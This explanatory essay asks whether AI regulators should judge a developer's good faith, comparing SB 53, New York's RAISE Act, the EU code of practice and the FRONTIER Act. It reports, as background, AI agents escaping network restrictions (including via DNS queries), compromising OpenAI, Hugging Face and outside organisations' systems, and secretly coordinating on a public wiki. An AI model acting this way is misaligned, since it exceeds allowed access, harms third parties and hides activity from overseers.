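# Should AI oversight depend on judging whether a developer acts in good faith?

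## The question and the background it needs

Governments that regulate advanced AI must decide what their officials may consider about the companies they oversee. Officials can check whether a company has met each written requirement. They can also ask whether it acts in good faith, meaning that it is honest with the regulator and really tries to serve the purpose of a requirement. The question is open in the United States. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on the most capable AI systems, none of which Congress had passed.

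Suppose two companies, Developer A and Developer B, both train highly capable AI models and file the safety documents the law requires. Their documents are complete and, apart from the names, identical. But some years ago A had an incident with one of its models that the law required it to report. A's managers understood what had happened and kept it from the regulator, who later learned of it from someone else. A has since paid the fine. B has no such episode on its record. Should the law let the regulator treat the two differently now?

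The fine raises no difficulty, because the regulator can punish a proven breach without judging anyone's character. The dispute is over whether the old concealment entitles the regulator to read A's new documents with more suspicion. If so, officials gain a power over A that they could misuse, and B gains an advantage it may not deserve, since a company that has broken the rules without being caught also has a clean record. If not, B must take whatever precautions A makes necessary.

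### What the regulator can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them: Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Statutes need a sharper line than "most capable", and they usually draw it by the amount of calculation that went into training a model. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal bills, put the line at 10²⁶ operations in its July 2026 version, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). (Its sponsor has since revised the bill.)

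A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The July text would require larger developers to write, publish and follow one. The framework would cover the thresholds at which a risk counts as catastrophic, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the response to incidents, and decisions about releasing a model or using it inside the company. An independent auditor would check compliance every year.

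Officials don't see much of what a framework describes. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information because private industry holds most of the relevant knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep relying on developers' own investigations, even with strict regulation and a much larger auditing industry.

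An incident at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates the size of the gap. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers there noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only during an audit in July. AI agents under test had got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. If people with full access to the logs can miss such things for weeks, a regulator who reads a framework has little chance of finding them. It would also be wrong to treat every silence as dishonest, because a company cannot conceal what it has not yet understood,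 whereas Developer A's managers knew.

### Rules, standards, discretion and supervision

A rule is a legal requirement whose content lawmakers fix in advance. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. Drivers know beforehand exactly how fast they may go, and checking compliance is mostly mechanical. Their example for AI is a duty to evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before its release. An outsider can establish whether an evaluation took place, but less easily whether the company did it thoroughly.

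A standard is a requirement in general terms, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which gets its content when someone applies it. (Schuett and colleagues call this a principle and reserve "standard" for technical specifications.) For AI, the obvious example is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Senate negotiators wanted one for AI companies in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under such a duty, a company has to work out what reasonable care means for its own models, and an official or a court later decides whether it was right.

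Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. The words "up to" can create it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a penalty of "up to" $1 million per violation per day, so someone has to choose an amount between a token sum and $30 million for a single violation that lasts thirty days.

Supervision is continuing oversight of named companies by officials who have extensive information about them and discretion to act on it, the two elements of the definition Wills gives in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. A supervisor might sit in on a developer's internal meetings, learn of a new capability before the public does, and delay a release. The SAFE AI Act, another of the three federal bills, would come close to this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models and letting the Secretary of Commerce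 block a release. Without the discretion to act, officials can only evaluate. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators today can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad standards, having regulators watch closely how developers meet them, and moving towards precise rules as good practice becomes clear and regulators gain skill. They reason that nobody yet understands the risks well, that many safety practices are new, and that it is much easier to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate than to specify them in advance. They acknowledge that the gap between developers' commercial incentives and the public interest could favour either approach. It could favour rules, because companies with such incentives cannot be trusted to interpret a broad duty for themselves, or standards, because those companies will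 look for loopholes in a precise rule. The choice between rules and standards therefore depends partly on what one expects companies to do when nobody can check.

Their comparison of the two approaches applies directly to A and B. Rules formally treat every company the same, whereas standards can allow different treatment according to compliance history or other factors. They also list bias and arbitrariness among the dangers of standards. This contrast is a little too sharp, though. A legislature could write a rule requiring two audits a year instead of one for any developer that has concealed an incident in the past five years. Once someone had established the concealment, officials would have nothing left to judge, and A and B would still face different burdens. But such a rule cannot respond to circumstances such as whether A has replaced the managers responsible or whether the same people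 have merely become more careful.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Oversight can depend on a company's character only if the law regulates the company itself. Such a law covers everything a large developer does. A law can instead regulate individual models, with duties that begin when a model's training passes some threshold and concern its testing and release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company rather than the model, partly because thresholds based on training calculations become outdated. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. It belonged to a family of models that improve when they do more calculation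 while answering, which a count of training operations does not capture. The count is also hard to define, because it could include or exclude the calculations that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to start again. Each ambiguity gives companies a reason to keep their models just under the threshold. In their view, a law that applied only once a model showed dangerous properties would be worse, because it would discourage developers from looking for them.

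Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue, more relevantly here, that some serious risks come from how a developer behaves rather than from the features of any model. A developer may guard a powerful algorithm so carelessly that a foreign state steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. They think frontier AI resembles finance more than medicine in this respect. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

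Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting itself into subsidiaries that each spend less. They reply that the law already has ways of treating related companies as one, and that bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Regulators can catch much of this evasion by testing for common ownership and control, without any finding about motive. They admit that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if such capabilities spread widely.

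The idea has reached legislation in mixed forms. The July text of the FRONTIER Act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold for its basic tier, then adds heavier duties by company size. The "large" tier starts at $50 million in gross revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a statement from the office of Rep. Obernolte, who helped introduce the bill, a colleague praises it for tying coverage to research investment. California's and New York's laws also use a revenue test to separate "large" frontier developers from the rest, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

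None of this settles whether character should count. A law that regulates companies can take character into account, because a company, unlike a model, has a history of dealings with its regulator, but it doesn't have to. Ball and Ramakrishnan call their approach a framework for policy and leave the policies themselves open, partly because they may disagree with each other about them. The options they mention range from duties to disclose to something like nuclear regulation, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. A company-based law could rely entirely on facts an outsider can check, such as whether the developer spends more than $1 billion or has appointed a chief risk officer who reports to the board. A and B would give the same answers and get the same treatment.

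### Where a judgement of good faith can enter

A regulator could use a judgement about a developer's good faith when deciding whether to let it operate, how deeply to inspect it, how to interpret an ambiguous duty, what penalty to set, and whether to issue an emergency order. These are very different powers, but people often conflate them when arguing about trust in AI companies.

Requiring permission to operate is the most drastic option. Wills proposes that the law forbid training above a certain scale unless the developer submits to supervision, with loss of its licence as an extreme measure. The MONITOR Act, the third of the federal bills, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs the equivalent of a licensing system without authority from Congress. If good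 faith counts here, the regulator may refuse A permission even if its file is complete. Good faith counts for less when the evidence does not come from A, as under MONITOR, which relies on independent organisations to verify safety.

The stakes are lower with inspection. Every developer stays in business, but the regulator asks A for more records, interviews more of its staff and comes back sooner. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body, supervised by government, that would monitor repeat offenders more strictly. Wills adds the prospect of lighter oversight as an incentive for companies to volunteer information. This works only to the extent that supervisors can tell real candour from feigned candour, and if they wrongly trust B, they will miss things they should have inspected.

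Judgments of good faith can also affect how a regulator reads an ambiguous duty, which is easier to overlook. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires companies to report critical safety incidents, which include "loss of control". Suppose a model at each of companies A and B leaves its test environment for ten minutes and harms nothing, and neither company files a report. A regulator might accept B's view that this was not a loss of control but call the same view an evasion when A holds it. The same text would then impose different duties on different companies, and a third company couldn't know in advance which reading applied to it. The regulator could avoid this by using one definition for every company and considering any difference between A and B only when setting the penalty.

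Judgements of good faith are perhaps most familiar in deciding penalties, since courts in many fields already distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate breaches. By then the conduct is in the past, the evidence is available, and the company can respond to it before paying a penalty. But judging good faith at this stage does the least to prevent harm, because the harm may already have happened.

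An emergency reverses almost all of that. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, without notice if there is no time to give it. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), published days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Neither power formally depends on the developer's character. But if a company tells the Secretary that it has contained the problem, the Secretary has to decide how far to trust that assurance, and has less reason to trust it if the company is A.

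A person can consistently accept judgements of good faith at one point in oversight and reject them at another. Someone who mainly fears favouritism might allow them for inspections and penalties, where an error does less harm or a court can correct it, but not for licences. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe might insist on them in an emergency but want uniform penalties, so that no company can hope to persuade officials to reduce its penalty. However, discretion at one point can undermine a restriction at another. If the law forbids officials to consider a developer's past when they grant a licence, but lets them inspect for as long as they like before they decide, an official who distrusts the developer can never finish the inspection.

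## What good faith means for a company, and what counts as evidence of it

An official who distrusts a developer may suspect it of lying, withholding information, dodging the rules or merely being careless. People call most of these "bad faith", although each takes different evidence to establish and justifies a different response.

Legal definitions don't separate the different meanings of good faith well either. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that US states have adopted with variations, defines it as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". This combines a fact about someone's state of mind with a judgement about their conduct, though an honest person can still deal unfairly. For AI developers, it helps to distinguish four meanings.

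### Four meanings of good faith

The simplest meaning of good faith is honest belief. Suppose Developer B tells the regulator that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. If the people at B who say so believe it, B is honest, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

A company can comply fully and still lack candour, because candour also means volunteering what the regulator would want to know. Stan reported in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026) that two outside researchers had found 15,000 edits to a German wiki by searching the open web. OpenAI's AI agents had used the site to coordinate with one another, and Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Its silence may not have breached any reporting deadline. Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI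 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI had signed do not cover this kind of event.

A company can also be candid about one thing and not another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, wrote that OpenAI had left the wiki out of what two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate after the attack on Hugging Face. Yet METR (2026) thanked OpenAI in its report on the attack for its "willingness to share broader datasets".

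The other two meanings of good faith are trying to serve a rule's purpose and merely not intending to evade it. For example, a rule might require developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. A developer that runs only the cheapest acceptable tests isn't evading the rule, but it isn't trying to find the dangers either. A developer that calls a new model a minor update to avoid the tests is evading the rule.

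Candour deserves the most weight of the four. Regulators depend on developers for most of what they know, so when a company hides things, every other judgement about it becomes less reliable. Candour is also easier to investigate, because officials can use emails and logs to establish what managers knew, when they knew it and what they told the regulator. Officials deciding whether a company tried to serve a rule's purpose must first agree on what the purpose was, then guess at the company's motives.

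### Competence and agreement are separate questions

In September 2026 an OpenAI model under test bypassed its network restrictions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. This was a failure of competence, and nothing about it suggests that anyone lied. A regulator has good reason to worry about a company that cannot stop its model, but the remedy is a better shutdown system, which an outsider can test.

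The philosopher Annette Baier drew a related distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. They might be disappointed if he overslept, but he would not have let them down, because they had never counted on his good will. A regulator relies on a developer in the same way when it expects accurate reports because false ones carry heavy fines. Trust would require the regulator to count on the developer's honesty where no fine would enforce it.

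A developer can disagree with the government and still act in good faith. If it tells officials that their rule is foolish, explains why, and then obeys it, it has been honest and has evaded nothing. It may even be more useful to officials than a developer that praises every proposal.

### Why a company's intent is hard to establish

A company can make a false statement without any employee lying, because the people who write its safety documents may not be the people who run the tests. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Several later courts have refused to establish intent this way, because a company isn't dishonest merely because two honest employees each know half the facts. On the 1987 approach, OpenAI knew about the unauthorised network traffic as soon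 as its engineers noticed it in May 2026, but that doesn't show that anyone meant to hide it.

Company decisions also involve several groups of people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. The advisers might recommend a safeguard because they fear for the public, and the leaders might approve it because they fear lawsuits. The company would then have acted well, but not from any single motive.

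A company's leaders and owners also change. If the managers who concealed Developer A's incident have left, a regulator that still holds it against A is partly judging people who had no part in it. But if regulators disregard a company's record whenever its management changes, the company can escape a bad one by replacing a few executives. Regulators would do better to check whether the conditions that made concealment attractive, such as bonuses tied to release dates, still exist.

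The most serious difficulty is that the company may have had to give up very little to behave well so far. If a developer has always delayed a release for a week when its safety staff asked, that doesn't show what it would do if they asked for a year and a competitor was about to overtake it. The sums at stake in frontier AI have grown quickly, so even a record of honest conduct from 2024 is weak evidence of how a company would make a much more expensive decision now.

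### Ranking the evidence

A piece of evidence is informative to the extent that a company acting in good faith is more likely to produce it than one that isn't. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a developer is as likely to be candid as not. If 95% of candid companies and 90% of the others publish a noble mission statement, seeing one raises the regulator's estimate that the developer is candid from 50% to about 51%. If 60% of candid companies but only 10% of the others would report an incident that outsiders were unlikely to discover, seeing such a report raises the estimate from 50% to about 86%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that is easy to fake should change the regulator's estimate very little.

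Mission statements rank at the bottom as evidence of good faith, close to calls for rules that do not yet exist. In September 2026, with its own training paused, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI gave up little by saying so then, though opposing such a requirement would now embarrass the company.

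Governance structures are somewhat harder to fake, but a company can easily set up a safety committee that never stops anything. The important evidence is whether the committee has ever refused something the chief executive wanted.

How a company treats its internal critics is better evidence, because employees are among the few people who can contradict its account. OpenAI and Anthropic both used to have agreements that stopped some departing staff from criticising the company. OpenAI gave its agreements up in May 2024, after they became public, and Anthropic addressed its own that July, after a public complaint. Both changes are weak evidence of good faith because they followed exposure. Anthropic now shares unredacted reports on the risks of its models with staff who have ordinary clearance, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This is stronger evidence, because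 many informed employees would see a false report and could contradict it.

Prompt incident reports are stronger evidence still, provided that they come before anyone else finds out. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they punish companies, similarly reserve the largest reduction for self-reporting to those that come forward promptly and before an imminent threat of disclosure or investigation. By that test, Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 carry considerable weight. Two of the companies whose systems its models had entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic alerted them, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's next batch of disclosures carries less weight. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported it on 16 September, less than two weeks after the company had confirmed the wiki incident.

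Regulators should not judge a company's good faith only by how many incidents it reports. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that never looks, and if regulators hold the total against it, it will search less.

Past concealment is the strongest evidence of bad faith, because no company would fake it. Officials still need to show that someone with authority understood the facts and chose to withhold them. A clean record like Developer B's is much weaker evidence of good faith.

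The strongest evidence of good faith is a company giving up a large sum to avoid a risk to other people, because an unscrupulous company would rarely do the same. But self-interest is hard to rule out. For example, 千龙网 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability work after its incidents and paused non-essential training. This must have been expensive, but a company that cared only about its own reputation might have done it too.

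### Why political speech should not count

Officials should not count a company's political speech as evidence of good or bad faith. Praise for the government is as easy to produce as a mission statement. Once officials reward it, every company will offer it, and it will lose whatever value it had as evidence. If officials punish criticism, they lose the advice of the people who best understand where a rule will fail, and in the United States they may violate the First Amendment. The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic in 2026, which grew out of a disagreement over military uses of its models, shows how easily officials can mistake disagreement for bad faith.

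Lobbying is harder to judge because a developer can sincerely want regulation and still think a given bill would do harm. Some critics of Anthropic count its efforts to weaken particular safety bills as evidence of bad faith, especially as the company says it favours regulation. Officials should disregard a developer's position on a bill and look only at its factual claims about its own conduct. If a company falsely tells legislators that it already runs a certain test, that counts against it whether it supported or opposed the bill.

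### The sincere gambler and the cynical complier

A developer's leaders may honestly believe that their model is safe, tell the regulator everything and have no wish to evade any rule, yet rely on badly inadequate tests. They have acted in good faith in all four senses but are still dangerous. The regulator should demand better tests or stop the release, but it has no reason to treat the company as a liar. The case is different if the leaders know the tests are inadequate and go ahead anyway. Delaware's courts, which decide much of American company law, treat a director's conscious disregard of a known duty as bad faith, even if the director didn't wish to cause harm.

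A developer might care nothing for public safety but meet every requirement because its lawyers have worked out that this is cheapest. It would deserve no penalty, even though it isn't trying to serve the purpose of the rules. Its attitude would matter only in situations the rules don't cover. If this company had been in OpenAI's position over the wiki, it would have checked the reporting deadlines, found that none applied and said nothing. A regulator that knew the company's attitude would not be reassured by its silence and would ask it direct questions. This is a modest difference in treatment, but it could matter a lot because AI rules leave so much out.

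### Anthropic's replacement of its commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out the precautions that more capable models would need, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and turned some of the most demanding precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, stress that Anthropic did not lower any precaution already in force. Anthropic also promised regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

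Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it partly by arguing that nobody can write good binding promises years in advance. His more interesting argument is that the old policy made it harder to judge models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a damaging pause, possibly for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, or that the precautions were adequate, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He accepts that the company had given people the impression that it had bound itself.

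Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, but thinks it still broke important promises that people had relied on. Employees had told outsiders that the policy would constrain the company, and had used it to answer critics. He thinks Anthropic should now say that it "intends" to do things, and stop using the word "committed".

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the first two versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exceptions. The first let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its precautions if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent precautions. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment to pause had always been conditional and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, but they fault the company for not correcting people who read the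 commitment as binding. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3, but came to think it better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

The four meanings of good faith give different answers. Anthropic did not evade its policy, because it openly replaced the text instead of pretending that a model fell below a threshold. It was candid in February 2026, but its candour before that was poor. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and although a company need not publish its internal debates, Anthropic could have told people at any time not to count on a pause. It is hard to say whether the original promise was honest, because people inside the company seem to have understood it in different ways. Whether version 3 serves the old policy's purpose depends on whether that purpose was to push companies into taking better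 precautions or to keep risk below a fixed level, which Anthropic no longer promises to do alone.

This does not show that Anthropic lies to officials. If regulators punished companies for revising their policies openly, other companies would quietly reinterpret theirs instead. But regulators should give little weight to any developer's promise to make a large sacrifice later if the developer can rewrite the promise before then.

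### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The model that escaped its restrictions on 20 September was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI published a technical report and said that it had paused training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The company resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access for frontier training runs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

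Some of this is evidence of good faith. OpenAI disclosed the incident after five days, whereas it had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. It also decided not to restart the training run involved, according to 千龙网, and so gave up some of the work it had already paid for.

However, ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers stayed open throughout the pause, so its main sources of income were safe. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, and a cynical company might well have done the same. By then it had acknowledged dozens of incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and another escape during an unpaused run would have been very hard to explain. Its report may also have been incomplete. Kahn notes that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and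 20 September. If OpenAI knew of this when it published the report, the company was less candid than it looked, and if it did not know, the problem was again competence.

The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August may be better evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for any model at that level. The company could have waited for firmer evidence, the temptation Karnofsky described at Anthropic, but it slowed down on a preliminary finding. We can't know whether it would have done so without the Hugging Face scandal.

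OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could test that claim by timing a halt, whatever they thought of the company's motives.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Less evidence is available about the other large developers. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model in development had hacked a third party's system, and attributed this to a testing contractor's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). To judge Meta's candour, a regulator would also need to know how long the company had known about the hack. The nearest equivalents for Google DeepMind and xAI are older and concern late safety documents. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published the model's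 safety documentation. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one that August.

These lapses look minor beside OpenAI's, but the comparison is unfair to the companies that have disclosed most. A developer with few known incidents may have safer models, poorer monitoring or less candour, and the public record does not show which. A regulator could start by asking every developer which logs it has searched, what it found and when its managers first knew.

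## What current AI laws and bills take on trust

California's AI law leaves most safety decisions to developers and gives the state a few ways to punish them for misdescribing those decisions. It does not require a developer to answer if a state official asks which logs it has searched. The bills before Congress would have outsiders do more of the checking, though the developer would usually choose and pay them.

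### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than training operations. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology, which recommends updates to these definitions every year, to consider whether anyone but the developer could verify them.

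SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the protection of model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. However, the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each one. A developer that plans a week of testing before a release complies, and so does one that plans three months. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to accept the justification.

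Once a large developer has written its framework, though, it can be fined for not following it. A company that promises a lot therefore takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. In the first alleged breach of SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in early 2026 that OpenAI had not followed its own framework.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they could lawfully report no outside involvement. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

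A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is hurt, so a model that left its test environment and harmed nobody would need no report on that ground. This narrow definition gives officials less room to interpret the duty differently for different developers, but it also means developers don't have to tell the state about such near misses. It is harder to define when deception by a model must be reported. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges this first, and an official who later learns of an unreported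 episode has to decide whether that judgment was defensible.

Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties under the law but faces no civil penalty for neglecting them. The clause does not mention a company's record, so A's old concealment would matter only if a court treated it as making a new violation more severe. The law also gives no official the power to stop a model.

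### The good-faith exception

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

A developer needs to satisfy both conditions. Suppose B claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and the claim is false. If B's staff believed it after thorough tests, the exception protects B. If they believed it after one afternoon of testing, their belief was honest but probably not reasonable, so B is probably not protected. The exception also does not apply if the tests looked sound but the managers who approved the claim thought it was false.

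Good faith is only a defence here. The Attorney General can bring a case over a false statement without first alleging dishonesty, and a developer with a good reputation gets no lighter treatment in the meantime. A company that misses a reporting deadline or fails to follow its own framework can't use the defence, even if it acted sincerely.

The text does not settle who has to prove good faith, which could decide many cases because the evidence of what managers believed is mostly in the company's own emails. In whistleblower cases, by contrast, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, who are also the most likely to know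 whether a public statement was honest.

An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exception among several changes that met opponents' concerns. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. An auditor's file would have been the best evidence of whether a statement was reasonable when the company made it. Without that file, the Attorney General depends more on whistleblowers and on whatever records the company kept.

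### Putting "trust but verify" into practice

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed for better rules. It trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it relies on public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

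SB 53 relies much more clearly on trust than on verification. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives the office no inspectors and no right to search a developer's logs. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

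They also treat several basic matters as California's to decide as it implements the law, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A more detailed framework would give the Attorney General more to enforce. Sorting reports could unintentionally bring in judgements of character if officials got into the habit of opening A's reports first.

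One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, but California is relying on a small pool of experts from which the companies also recruit.

### New York and Illinois

New York came close to enacting a stricter law. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature had passed. That version required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would have let officials challenge a developer's precautions as well as its description of them.

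The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a fixed rule based on a company's record rather than its motives. The act also creates an AI office inside the state's financial regulator and takes effect in January 2027.

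In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which includes a requirement for independent audits that California had dropped. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies this requirement as the main difference from the other two states. An audit lets someone outside the company examine whether it followed its framework, but it helps less if the framework commits the company to very little.

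### The European Union's code of practice

In Europe, a company's good faith can count before anyone accuses it of anything. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can choose to sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, that offers one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

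Under that chapter, signatories write their own frameworks and set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as developers do in California. But they must also give the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision to release each model, and they must usually bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office can then question whether the precautions are adequate as well as whether the company described them accurately.

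The Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that they would benefit from increased trust. Other companies must show by different means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. In its published answers to questions about the code, the Commission also said that the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not implemented everything straight after signing. It would regard them as acting in good faith and help them reach full compliance.

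This was a generous presumption to base on a signature. Signing does put some burden on a company, since it gives officials more to check, but most of the largest developers signed, so a signature does little to distinguish the candid ones. If Developer A, with its record of concealment, had signed and Developer B had chosen to comply in its own way, only A would have received the presumption.

The Commission mainly had the first year in mind, before it could fine anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing a code can still help a developer, because the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel,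 reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers to reduce the risk instead, the Commission may make that offer binding and close the matter. Officials then have to judge whether the provider will do what it offered, though they can fine it if it doesn't.

### What the FRONTIER Act would check

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, begins with the same kind of self-written framework, but an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Large developers would also have to file an annual statement of their owners and contacts, and pay a fee, before developing or operating a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but no official would have to approve the company.

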